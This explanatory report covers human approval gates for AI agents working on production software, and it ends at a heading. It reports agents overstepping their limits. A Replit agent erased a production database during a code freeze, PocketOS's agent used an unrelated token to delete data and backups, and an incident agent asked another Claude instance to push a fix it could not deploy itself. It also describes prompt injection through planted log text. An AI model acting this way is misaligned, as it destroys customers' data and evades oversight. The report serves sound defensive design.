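# Human review of AI agents that deploy software, fix security flaws and respond to production incidents

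## How AI agents reach production systems, and what a gate is

In human review of AI agents in production, an AI system prepares changes to live software and a person decides whether they take effect. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and calling tools. Production means the live systems and data that customers use. Most companies also keep test and staging copies, where a mistake doesn't harm anyone outside the company. Many organisations let agents work fairly freely on these copies but require a person's approval to deploy software, fix security flaws or respond to incidents in production.

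### One small change, from request to running service

Suppose an online shop rejects surnames with apostrophes, so a customer named O'Brien cannot check out. The support team files a request for a fix. The fix takes only a few lines of code, but it goes through the same steps as a large change.

An agent can pick up the request, search the code for the cause and draft a plan. It can do little damage at this point, but it is already reading text that strangers wrote. If the customer's complaint contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them, an attack called prompt injection. Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company designs its defences partly against agents hijacked this way.

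The agent then edits a private copy of the code. It deletes a filter that rejects apostrophes so that O'Brien can check out. But attackers also use apostrophes to insert commands into carelessly written database queries, and the filter may have been the only thing stopping them. The fix looks right for O'Brien but could expose every customer's record to theft. It has done no harm yet because the code runs only on the agent's own machine. The harm an agent can do while writing code depends on what that machine can reach. Anthropic has moved its coding to remote virtual machines that can contact only approved network destinations, which leaves a hijacked agent few places to send stolen data.

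Automated tests come next. Agents write tests, rerun the ones that fail and repair broken builds. But an agent that misunderstood the filter will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests, and the test will pass because O'Brien checks out. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, deal with this by requiring strict isolation between the agent that writes the code and the agent that defines its tests or reviews the result (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, *AI in SRE*).

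The proposed change, or pull request, now goes to review. At Anthropic, several agents read each one, each with a narrow task, and the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, though this figure doesn't show how many flaws were caught. The danger at this step is a wrong verdict. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), a paper on agents in build and release pipelines, warns that reviewers may trust what an agent wrote without good reason, which could make a subtle vulnerability that passes the tests harder to spot than an ordinary malicious change.

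Merging puts the change into the shared code that everyone builds on. More than half of Anthropic's code is now merged through an in-house version of an agent called Claude Tag, while engineers set the intent and are responsible for final approval. Merged code must still be released before customers use it. Some companies release every merge automatically, so a bad merge reaches customers without anyone making a further decision.

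Deployment puts the change into production, where it can affect the shop's database. The mechanical part has long been automated. A pipeline, which is a scripted series of steps, copies the new version to the servers once certain conditions are met. An agent can repair a failed pipeline run. With enough permission it could also rewrite the pipeline's rules, which Barnes and colleagues treat as a different kind of power. They distinguish data-plane authority, which covers local work such as generating a patch or rerunning a test, from control-plane authority, which covers changes to deployment policies, approval gates or the thresholds that trigger a rollback. A bad patch spoils one release, but a weakened approval rule also lets through later bad releases. No system that Barnes and colleagues examined let an agent alter the control plane without human approval. They worked partly from vendors'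 public documentation, which they concede may be incomplete or coloured by marketing, so private systems could well differ.

After deployment, monitoring tracks error rates, response times and logs. When an alert fires at Anthropic, Claude reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes the report on what went wrong and in some cases writes the code to fix it. This can save a lot of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic would normally expect to take two to three days. This is a single case, and the company picked it. An agent that only reads can still mislead the people who rely on it. Barnes and colleagues point out that crafted log messages could steer an agent's repairs.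 An attacker could plant one in the shop's logs by typing it into the surname field.

If monitoring shows a problem, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, which returns a system to its earlier version or configuration. An agent with the right permissions can start one. But when dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, a rollback removes all of them, including bug fixes and security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. For the shop, a rollback would restore the filter but might also remove yesterday's patch to the payment page.

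### Preparing an action and carrying it out

The same few lines of code can belong to any of the three tasks, depending on why someone wants to release them. The original release of the O'Brien change is a deployment. Rewriting the unsafe database query is a security fix, meaning a change that should remove a vulnerability or block its exploitation. If thieves are already copying records, the engineers on duty are doing incident response. Their first concern is mitigation, which means stopping the harm without necessarily removing its cause, for example by switching off the checkout page.

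In practice, the tasks differ mostly in urgency. An ordinary deployment can usually wait until morning. A security fix needs to be in place before someone else finds and exploits the flaw, and AI has made flaws faster to find. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software, enough that the bottleneck became patching flaws rather than finding them. During an incident, the damage grows by the minute.

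In each task, an agent can do nearly all the work without changing production. It can write the patch, assemble the release, or diagnose the outage and draft the command that would end it. A mistake in this preparation only wastes some effort as long as nobody acts on it, but carrying out the action changes live systems. Permissions limit Anthropic's alert agent to preparation. It can write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but it cannot deploy the fix it has written.

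Preparation leaves time for review, though it can still do harm, since production logs may hold customers' data. Google's engineers require every tool that an agent uses on production to support a dry run, which reports what an action would change without changing it. A reviewer can then see the likely effect as well as the agent's description of it.

### What a gate does

A gate stops an action until a named condition is met. The condition may be mechanical, such as a passing test, but in this report it is usually a person's approval. The gated tier is the set of tasks that must always pass a gate before they affect production. Anthropic sorts its code by risk in this way and requires strict human approval for some entire codebases.

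Clinton recounts that after a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent, which could not deploy anything, asked another Claude instance over Slack to push the fix. The second instance could write code, and nobody had told the agent to ask. A human review gate caught the request, as the designers intended. Clinton concluded that a boundary has to cover an agent's access to other agents, and that it should apply to access and actions rather than to the model's instructions.

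Only approval before an action is a gate in the strict sense. Organisations also use two looser forms of oversight. The three differ greatly in what the human can prevent, but people often describe them all as having "a human in the loop".

Review after an action examines it once it has taken effect. Anthropic logs every automated approval of a code change with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards risky changes. This finds patterns of error and helps correct later decisions, but it comes too late to protect records that have already leaked.

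Supervision with the power to interrupt sits between the two, where the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress, blocks new ones or withdraws the agents' right to act alone across the whole fleet. This helps with an operation that takes twenty minutes, but not with a command that deletes a table in one second, because nobody can press the button in time.

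Google combines these forms in AI Operator, an agent that investigates production alerts and chooses a mitigation. For critical operations, a person must first accept its proposal. For minor incidents, it executes the mitigation on its own, waits a set period, and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. Such a mitigation is close to a pre-approved action, which people authorise in advance within narrow limits. Even then, if a separate safety system detects an elevated risk or an abnormal state in production, it holds the action and sends an approval request to an engineer.

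### Limiting the damage of a wrong action

How much a gate has to catch depends on how bad a mistake could be, and engineers have a small vocabulary for that. (Which tasks deserve a gate is a separate decision that builds on it.)

Blast radius is the number of systems, users or records that one wrong action can harm, and it changes with circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking one group of machines out of the pool that receives traffic. The remaining machines can absorb the load on a quiet day but may not during a regional peak, when the same command becomes dangerous.

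Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, and how quickly and completely. Fully rolling back a deployment may undo very little of the harm it caused. The shop can restore its old checkout code in minutes, for example, but it cannot take back the addresses that a thief copied in the meantime.

A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of machines or users and widens it only if measurements stay normal. The shop might send the new checkout to one percent of visitors, watch the error rate for an hour, then go to ten percent. If the new code crashed, the error rate would reveal it while the other 99 percent of visitors were unaffected. A staged rollout would help much less with the database flaw, because an unexploited security hole produces no errors to measure.

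Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, as with the three permissions of Anthropic's alert agent. Google's engineers also apply the rule to identity, so an agent must not run on the standing credentials of the developer who built it and gets access only on demand. Organisations may also begin in shadow mode, where they record an agent's decisions without acting on them, and compare them with people's. Anthropic does something similar with each new AI reviewer, requiring a person to approve its comments until people trust the reviewer.

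### Why the question is pressing

By the companies' own account, the amount of code reaching these gates has grown very quickly. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that AI generated, and engineers approved, 75 percent of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the autumn before. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as 25 percent. At Anthropic the share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80 percent in May 2026. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company claims more than 90 percent for September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

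Companies that sell AI coding tools reported all of these numbers themselves. Infobae notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the prospectus or make clear how much generated code goes live without human editing, and that it acknowledges no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The rise from 80 to 90 percent may partly reflect a change in what was counted. The May figure counts lines merged to production, and Anthropic said alongside it that its leaders already put the share at 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code.

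The figures for volume are even harder to reconcile. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. That is more than a fivefold increase in three months, and at least part of it seems likely to come from the two figures counting different things. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. But a person or a tool still has to check the extra code, whether or not it is useful.

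Review is therefore a greater burden than it used to be. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck in its work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that reviewers who had to read four to ten times as much code line by line would tire and start rubber-stamping changes. This decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue, and it means that adding gates can weaken each one. Review can also delay the response to an incident. Google gives the agents that gather background on a new alert about two minutes, because any delay in mitigation is harmful. An engineer just woken by the alert may need longer than that to understand the action the agent proposes.

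Skipping review can lead to an outage or a breach. An agent works faster than a person and across more machines, so its mistakes can spread further before anyone notices. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the risk that a single errant prompt could bring down global serving infrastructure. The first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed." At the online shop, a review of the O'Brien change might have taken ten minutes and saved the customer database, if the reviewer knew what the filter was for.

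## Deciding which tasks need a person's approval

The online shop also corrects spelling mistakes in its help pages, and a ten-minute review of each correction would mostly waste an engineer's time. Six properties of a task do much to show where review is useful. It makes sense to check them in a fixed order, because the first two are often enough to decide whether the task needs approval.

### Six properties of a task

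Blast radius is the first factor to consider because it limits how large the loss can be. The relevant measure is the worst plausible case, not the usual one. A fault in a new checkout page can affect every customer, while an error in a help page affects only the few people who read it before someone corrects it.

The next factor is whether the action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring a system exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The O'Brien change fails the last condition as soon as a thief copies a record. Undoing an action can also do damage. In one of their database tests, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row added later, and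 the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

Researchers differ on whether a backup makes an action reversible. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for intercepting risky agent actions, rates an action as high-risk if nobody could undo it without backups or support tickets. Waghmare and Sufi treat an action as reversible if there is a saved copy and the software confirms the copy before the action runs. The stricter rule seems safer for a first sorting of tasks, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

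Production deployment is hard to classify. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of agent action by how hard they are to undo. It rates drafting code as fully reversible, merging it as semi-reversible, and deploying to production as irreversible and "risk-amplifying", in the same class as altering permissions. That rating is too strict for a deployment that breaks a page layout but about right for one that leaks customer data.

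The third property is how easily someone can check the work. A reviewer can judge a spelling correction at a glance, but the deleted apostrophe filter looked like a sensible fix. If automated checks can show whether the work is right, a person's review adds little. If neither a machine nor a person can tell good work from bad, approval is a formality, and a person should probably do the task with the agent's help instead.

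After that comes how soon an error would show, which may be minutes for a crash and months for a security hole.

The fifth property is whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads. An attacker will aim for the most damaging action the agent can take, while ordinary mistakes usually do less harm than that. A long record of good behaviour on harmless inputs therefore doesn't show how the agent will behave when someone has planted instructions in a log file or a vulnerability report.

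The harm from delay is the last factor to assess because it is the main argument against requiring approval, and nobody can weigh it before knowing what the requirement protects. Because urgency doesn't make an action safer, it is a reason to speed up approval or give it in advance.

The table shows scores for the three gated tasks and two routine ones on these properties. The scores are judgements about a typical case at a company like the shop, and a particular deployment could score quite differently.

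| | Production deployment | Security fix | Incident response | Documentation edit | Test addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | High: every user of the service | High: every user of the service | High: sometimes the whole fleet | Low: readers of one page | Low: the build system |
| Reversibility | Partial: code yes, leaked or altered data no | Partial: a rollback reopens the hole | Varies: a restart is easy to recover from, deleted data may not be | Nearly full | Nearly full |
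| Ease of checking | Medium | Low: hard to prove that every attack now fails | Low: the system keeps changing and time is short | High | Medium: a passing test may test the wrong thing |
| How soon errors show | Minutes for crashes, months for hidden flaws | Late: an incomplete fix raises no alarm | Usually minutes | Late, but with little harm | Late: a weak test lets later faults through |
| Attacker influence | Medium: requests and outside code | High: reports and exploit code from strangers | High: logs and alerts | Low to medium | Low to medium |
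| Cost of delay | Usually low | High: the flaw stays open | Very high: damage grows by the minute | Very low | Low |

Adding tests scores a little worse than one might expect, because code that repeats a mistake will pass a test based on the same misunderstanding, like the one for the apostrophe filter. It is probably enough for a person to read a sample of the new tests.

### When approval pays for itself

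A table like this ranks tasks but doesn't determine which ones need approval. That decision requires comparing the harm a review is likely to prevent with the time it takes.

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful once it has passed automated tests, and L the loss if a harmful action goes through. Let r be the share of these harmful actions that a reviewer stops. Each review costs c in the reviewer's time and d in delay.

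Without review, the expected loss on each action is p × L. With review, a share 1 − r of the harmful actions still gets through, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the company pays c + d every time. Review is worth having when

p × (1 − r) × L + c + d < p × L

which simplifies to

**p × r × L > c + d**

Suppose a production deployment has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500,000 loss, and a reviewer stops half of harmful changes. The expected benefit of approval is 0.01 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $2,500. If the review and delay together cost $200, approval is clearly worthwhile.

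In a hypothetical documentation edit, the agent is twice as likely to make a mistake, at 2 percent, but a mistake costs only $50. With the same reviewer, the expected benefit of review is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50, or 50 cents. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, 50 cents pays for 18 seconds, which is too little time to review the edit.

Nobody knows p or r precisely, so it helps to check how wrong the estimates could be before the decision changes. The deployment gate would break even if the reviewer stopped only 4 percent of harmful changes. If a much better model cut p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the gate's benefit would fall to $250, still slightly more than its cost. For the documentation edit, even a perfect reviewer would save only a dollar.

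The six properties affect these quantities. Blast radius and reversibility determine most of L, ease of checking affects both r and c, and an attacker's influence raises p. When the company releases in stages, L also depends on how soon an error shows. Suppose the shop sends each release to 1 percent of visitors first and stops at the first sign of trouble. A crash might then cost $5,000 instead of $500,000, and the benefit of approval would fall to $25, well below its $200 cost. The hidden database flaw would still cost the full amount. A company with good staged rollouts might therefore ask its reviewers to concentrate on security and data access, and rely on monitoring to catch crashes.

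*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation that also accounts for errors spreading. In it, a is the share of actions that run without review, and h is the expected harm from one of them, which corresponds to p × L. The harm grows to h × (1 + βa) because unreviewed actions build on one another's mistakes, where β measures how strongly they do so. If β is zero, a person should review every action when h exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. This is the rule above with a perfect reviewer and no cost of delay.

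If errors do spread and h is below the cost of review, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / (2βh), provided this is at most 1. In the worked example, h is a third of the review cost and the best share is 0.78, which implies a β of about 1.3. A person should then review roughly a fifth of the actions, even though none of them would merit review on its own. The exact fraction depends on β, which nobody has measured. The idea may still apply to documentation, since other agents could read a wrong instruction and act on it.

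### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, so it gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. If an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $50 million and r is 0.5, the benefit of review is $250, barely more than its $200 cost. But a loss that large could close the shop, leaving it no later deployments over which to average the loss. It is sensible to require approval for such actions even when the calculated benefit is less than the cost of review.

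The rule also assumes that someone can estimate p, and people may not agree on which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded, and label 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among real engineers could be higher or lower.

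A company's past approval rate can be a misleading estimate of p. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of reviewers who correct every proposal before approving it. The approval rate is 100 percent, even though the agent would make the same serious error every time if it worked alone.

The value of r also depends on how much else the reviewer has to read. Turan modelled a reviewer who is fully reliable up to a certain number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to this reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64 percent of actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the percentages shouldn't guide staffing. But it is plausible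 that reviewing a trivial edit leaves less attention for the next serious request. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) therefore treats human attention as a separate budget, alongside money and risk.

Reviewers sometimes refuse good actions too. If they refuse a share f of these, and each refusal costs G, the cost side of the rule grows by (1 − p) × f × G. If f is 2 percent and G is $5,000, this adds $99 to the $200 cost for the invented deployment, which still passes easily. This added cost matters much more for security fixes and incidents, where a wrong refusal leaves a flaw unfixed or prolongs an outage.

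Some approvals exist so that a person is accountable for the decision. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) cites the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for strategic functions such as approving credit or opening accounts. A bank can't drop such a check even if it expects the check to save little.

### Two ready-made schemes

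Most teams won't estimate five quantities for every task, so published schemes replace them with a few coarse questions. *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the product-analytics software company PostHog, asks whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

If the work is hard to check and hard to undo, a person does it with the agent's help. For one such change, to the system that controls which customers see which features, an engineer at PostHog did the core by hand and gave the routine parts to agents. If the work is hard to check but easy to undo, such as making code more readable, the agent can draft it and a person judges the result. If it is easy to check but hard to undo, the agent works alone and the result is held for a final safety check. Another engineer had an agent rewrite the program that parses every database query, and barely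 read the code because he could check the output automatically. The company then ran the new parser in shadow mode before switching to it in stages. If the work is easy to check and easy to undo, such as style fixes and added tests, the agent can do it without supervision.

A better model lowers p, so PostHog overstates its case when it argues that the right level depends entirely on the task and not on how good the model is. But a tenfold improvement didn't change the decision in the invented deployment, so the advice is sounder than it may look. A bigger weakness is that neither question covers attackers. The guide's unsupervised group includes updates to outside software libraries, which are easy to test and reverse but bring in code that strangers wrote. The guide gives no measurements of how well the scheme has worked.

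Kang designed a more formal scheme for banks and other regulated businesses. It sorts each coding task into one of three tiers based on four properties: whether the code affects a function that regulators class as strategic, how close the code is to customers, whether a rollback would avoid harming them, and whether the work involves personal data.

| Tier | Main trigger | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
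| 1 | The code affects a strategic function | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the deployment |
| 2 | The code directly affects customers, or affects them indirectly and either involves personal data or is irreversible | Approves the deployment |
| 3 | Everything else | Nothing before release, but monitoring can call a person in |

A remaining task moves up to Tier 1 if its classification is uncertain or if it connects directly to a strategic function, and to Tier 2 if that connection is more distant. The O'Brien change would go to Tier 2. The scheme covers only writing and releasing code, so it has no tier for a command like draining a cell during an outage.

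The order of the rules causes problems because the procedure stops at the first one that matches. For example, a script that permanently deletes old internal records, with no link to customers or to any strategic function, ends up in Tier 3 and runs without approval. This happens because the irreversibility rule applies only to tasks that affect customers indirectly, and it contradicts Kang's description of Tier 3 as work that is low-risk on every property. Similarly, the check for an unsure classifier comes after the customer rules, so a doubtful customer-facing change gets Tier 2 when the fail-safe should have sent it to Tier 1. Anyone adopting the scheme should move the checks for uncertainty and irreversibility to the front.

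Kang evaluated the scheme only on paper, by comparing it with regulations and other frameworks and by estimating its effect on speed. Kang's central estimate is that a company would keep 91 percent of the speed of unsupervised agents, assuming that 70 percent of tasks fall in Tier 3 and keep 98 percent of their speed, 20 percent fall in Tier 2 and keep 85 percent, and the rest keep 55 percent. With other guesses, the estimate ranges from 84 to 97 percent. Kang acknowledges that no production data supports these inputs, so a company would need to use its own figures.

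A task can also move down a tier after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, if monitoring finds no anomalies, reviewers reject fewer than 5 percent of proposals and the compliance team agrees. Twenty is a small sample, because an agent that caused harm in one deployment out of ten would still have a 12 percent chance of completing 20 without causing any.

### Gating a task or gating an action

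Both schemes mostly sort whole tasks, but one task name can cover very different actions. A "deployment" may change the colour of a button or restructure the customer database. A "documentation edit" may alter an installation command that thousands of people paste into their terminals. Approval rules based on task names are simple to explain and leave little room for argument, but they can hold up the button change for approval while letting the new installation command through without it.

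Another approach is to judge each action by its details. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk by how easily an action can be undone and how much it could affect, so the same tool can fall in a low tier for a narrow read and a much higher one for a bulk export. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility, using rules based on the details of each request. Any tool the system doesn't recognise goes into the most restrictive class.

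They also tested three approval gates on recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A gate on high-severity actions alone would have required approval for that action in 9 of the 29 runs, and would have produced 1,087 requests across 1,209 harmless runs. A gate on any action that changed data would have covered 18 of the attacks, with 1,895 requests in the harmless runs. The third gate also tracked what the agent had read earlier and became stricter about any action that could send data out. It would have covered all 29 attacks, with 1,904 requests in the harmless runs.

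Nine more requests seems a small increase for catching eleven more attacks, but all eleven catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. The recordings also came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests. Still, the result illustrates that the need for approval can depend on what the agent has already done, which can't be judged from the task's name or a single action. For example, sending a message is routine unless the agent has already read the customer database.

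Judging individual actions takes work, and the judgements are debatable. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tool ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original and 67 were stricter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain. It recommends first blocking any action on a forbidden list, then allowing any on a low-risk list, and sending the rest to a person.

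Combining the two approaches seems best for deployments, security fixes and incident response. The task name sets the default, so anything that affects production waits for approval, and rules about individual actions exempt particular cases. An exemption should describe exactly what it allows. Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering a rating just because no dangerous keyword appears. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes the data. PostHog's approval agent sends a person any change that contains a word on its list of forbidden keywords, so it may miss a danger that nobody thought to list.

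### How rare irreversible actions are

Requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions might interrupt agents very little. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers of the company's public API and used Claude to classify each one. A tool call is a step in which an agent runs a command or uses a service. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, while about 80 percent came from agents with some kind of safeguard and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way.

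The last figure suggests that a company could require a person's approval for every irreversible step without reviewing most of what its agents do. But 0.8 percent is the share of calls that are irreversible, not the share of tasks. An agent might read and edit files 199 times and then deploy the result once. Only 0.5 percent of its calls would touch production, but that one call would carry nearly all of the risk. The figure is an even poorer guide to tasks because those with many small steps, such as coding, contribute more calls to the sample than short ones.

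The figure also doesn't measure the size of the losses. Anthropic had Claude score risk from 1 to 10, and deploying bug fixes and patches to production web applications averaged 3.6. The study lists this among its examples of riskier work, although the researchers treat the scores as comparisons rather than measurements. They couldn't always tell real actions from tests, or see what customers' own systems did afterwards. The 73 percent is probably an upper bound on human involvement, since Claude sometimes found it where there was none.

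Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It points to users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rise from 5 to 9 percent of the agent's turns. These figures don't show whether experienced users suffered less harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision. The conclusion is still reasonable for edits to a private copy of the code, where a person can usually interrupt in time. It is weaker for a production release that can expose customer records before anyone reacts. A company can let the agent carry out file operations without approval and still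 require a person to approve the deployment.

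## Enforcing approval through permissions rather than instructions

If an agent has no permission to deploy without a person's approval, the production system will reject any attempt to do so. Writing "ask a person before you deploy" in the agent's instructions is the easiest way to require approval, and the agent will probably comply most of the time, but nothing stops it if it goes ahead without asking. The instruction is only one of many pieces of text that influence what a language model does next, along with the task, the code and anything a stranger has planted in a log.

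Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, relied on instructions to restrain an agent from Replit, an online coding service. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, he told it eleven times not to change anything during a code freeze, when nobody may alter the software. The agent erased the production database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records, because it concluded that rebuilding the tables was the cleanest fix.

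Instructions can also change without anyone noticing. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns that a malicious pull request, or the agent itself, can rewrite the files that hold an agent's standing instructions. Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad proposals, and automated classifiers that judge each command can catch some of the rest. But neither requires a person to approve the agent's actions before they affect production.

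### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. For this it needed an API token, which serves as a password when one program calls another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company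 didn't know the token could also delete storage.

The agent then sent Railway a single command that deleted the volume holding the production database, along with its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds and that Railway did not ask for confirmation. He also says that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project's rules forbade destructive commands that nobody had requested.

When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This statement is weak evidence of what went wrong, though many headlines called it a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems produce such statements from patterns in their training data and the current conversation.

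Railway's own account supports the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the deletion took effect at once. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. A legal commentary on Mondaq wrongly describes the command as unauthenticated. Both Crane and Railway show it with a token attached, so a stricter login check would not have stopped it.

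Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment such as staging, although he concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be largely right, because the restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to production might have been able to delete the volume as well as manage the domains.

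Reports of the recovery also differ, mostly because they describe different days. Crane first wrote that his latest usable backup was three months old and that after more than 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. He spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* still reported significant gaps in it on 28 April. Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster.

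*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes. They were counting from when they got in touch directly, not from the deletion. A full recovery seems likely, though the evidence for it is the two companies' own statements.

Keeping the token off the agent's machine would have prevented the deletion, and so would a Railway rule requiring a person to approve every volume deletion. The 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion the same afternoon, though it would not have blocked the command.

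These controls are still needed as models improve. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after confusing production with a test environment.

### Identity and credentials

The first step in building a gate is to give each agent its own identity. Agents often run under the login of the developer who started them. As @IT notes, they then inherit that person's cloud credentials, pipeline tokens and connections to production databases, and an agent with an operator's permissions caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services.

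Approval also becomes meaningless if the agent shares a login with the person who must approve its work. Suppose an engineer named Alice must approve the O'Brien change at the online shop. If the agent works through Alice's account, it can approve the change itself, and the record will show her name. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google requires separate identities for agents partly so that they can never perform an action reserved for people. To test whether the identities are properly separated, a team can tell the agent to approve its own pull request in staging. The system should refuse, and the log should record the attempt under the agent's name.

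A separate identity would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent used a token that belonged to something else. The second step is therefore to remove standing credentials, as Google does. These credentials work at any time, whether or not anyone has approved an action. OWASP advises companies to keep production credentials out of development environments and to store secrets in a vault instead of the project's files. It also warns that listing a file in .gitignore, which keeps it out of the shared code, doesn't hide it from an agent that reads the disk.

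A team can test for standing credentials by searching everything the agent can read, including old configuration files and chat history, and trying each key it finds on production with a harmless request. None should work. The team can also plant a decoy token that raises an alarm when anyone uses it.

Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated server that issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. The server offers only a fixed set of tools, but this restricts an agent only while it has no other way in. PocketOS's agent went looking for another way in, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools means an agent can't go rogue is too strong.

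The third step is to make each permission cover one approved action and then expire. For the O'Brien change, this could work as follows:

1. The agent requests a deployment and names the service and the exact version of the code, using a fingerprint computed from the code's contents.
2. A person reviews that version and approves it.
3. The system issues a credential that can deploy that version to that service once, within the next 15 minutes.
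4. If anyone edits the code after the review, its fingerprint changes and the deployment fails.

Without the fingerprint, an agent could get approval for one version and deploy another. An attacker might cause this deliberately, or the agent might fix a typo after the review and accidentally introduce a new bug. The time limit matters because production also changes, and a cell that was safe to drain when the reviewer approved it may not be an hour later.

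A team can easily test whether permissions enforce approval. After a change is approved, someone alters one character of the code and tries to deploy it, then tries to use a credential twice and to use an expired one. All of these attempts should fail. If PocketOS's token had worked this way, the agent would have found a token that had already been used and had only allowed a change to one web domain.

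### Separating the proposal from the execution

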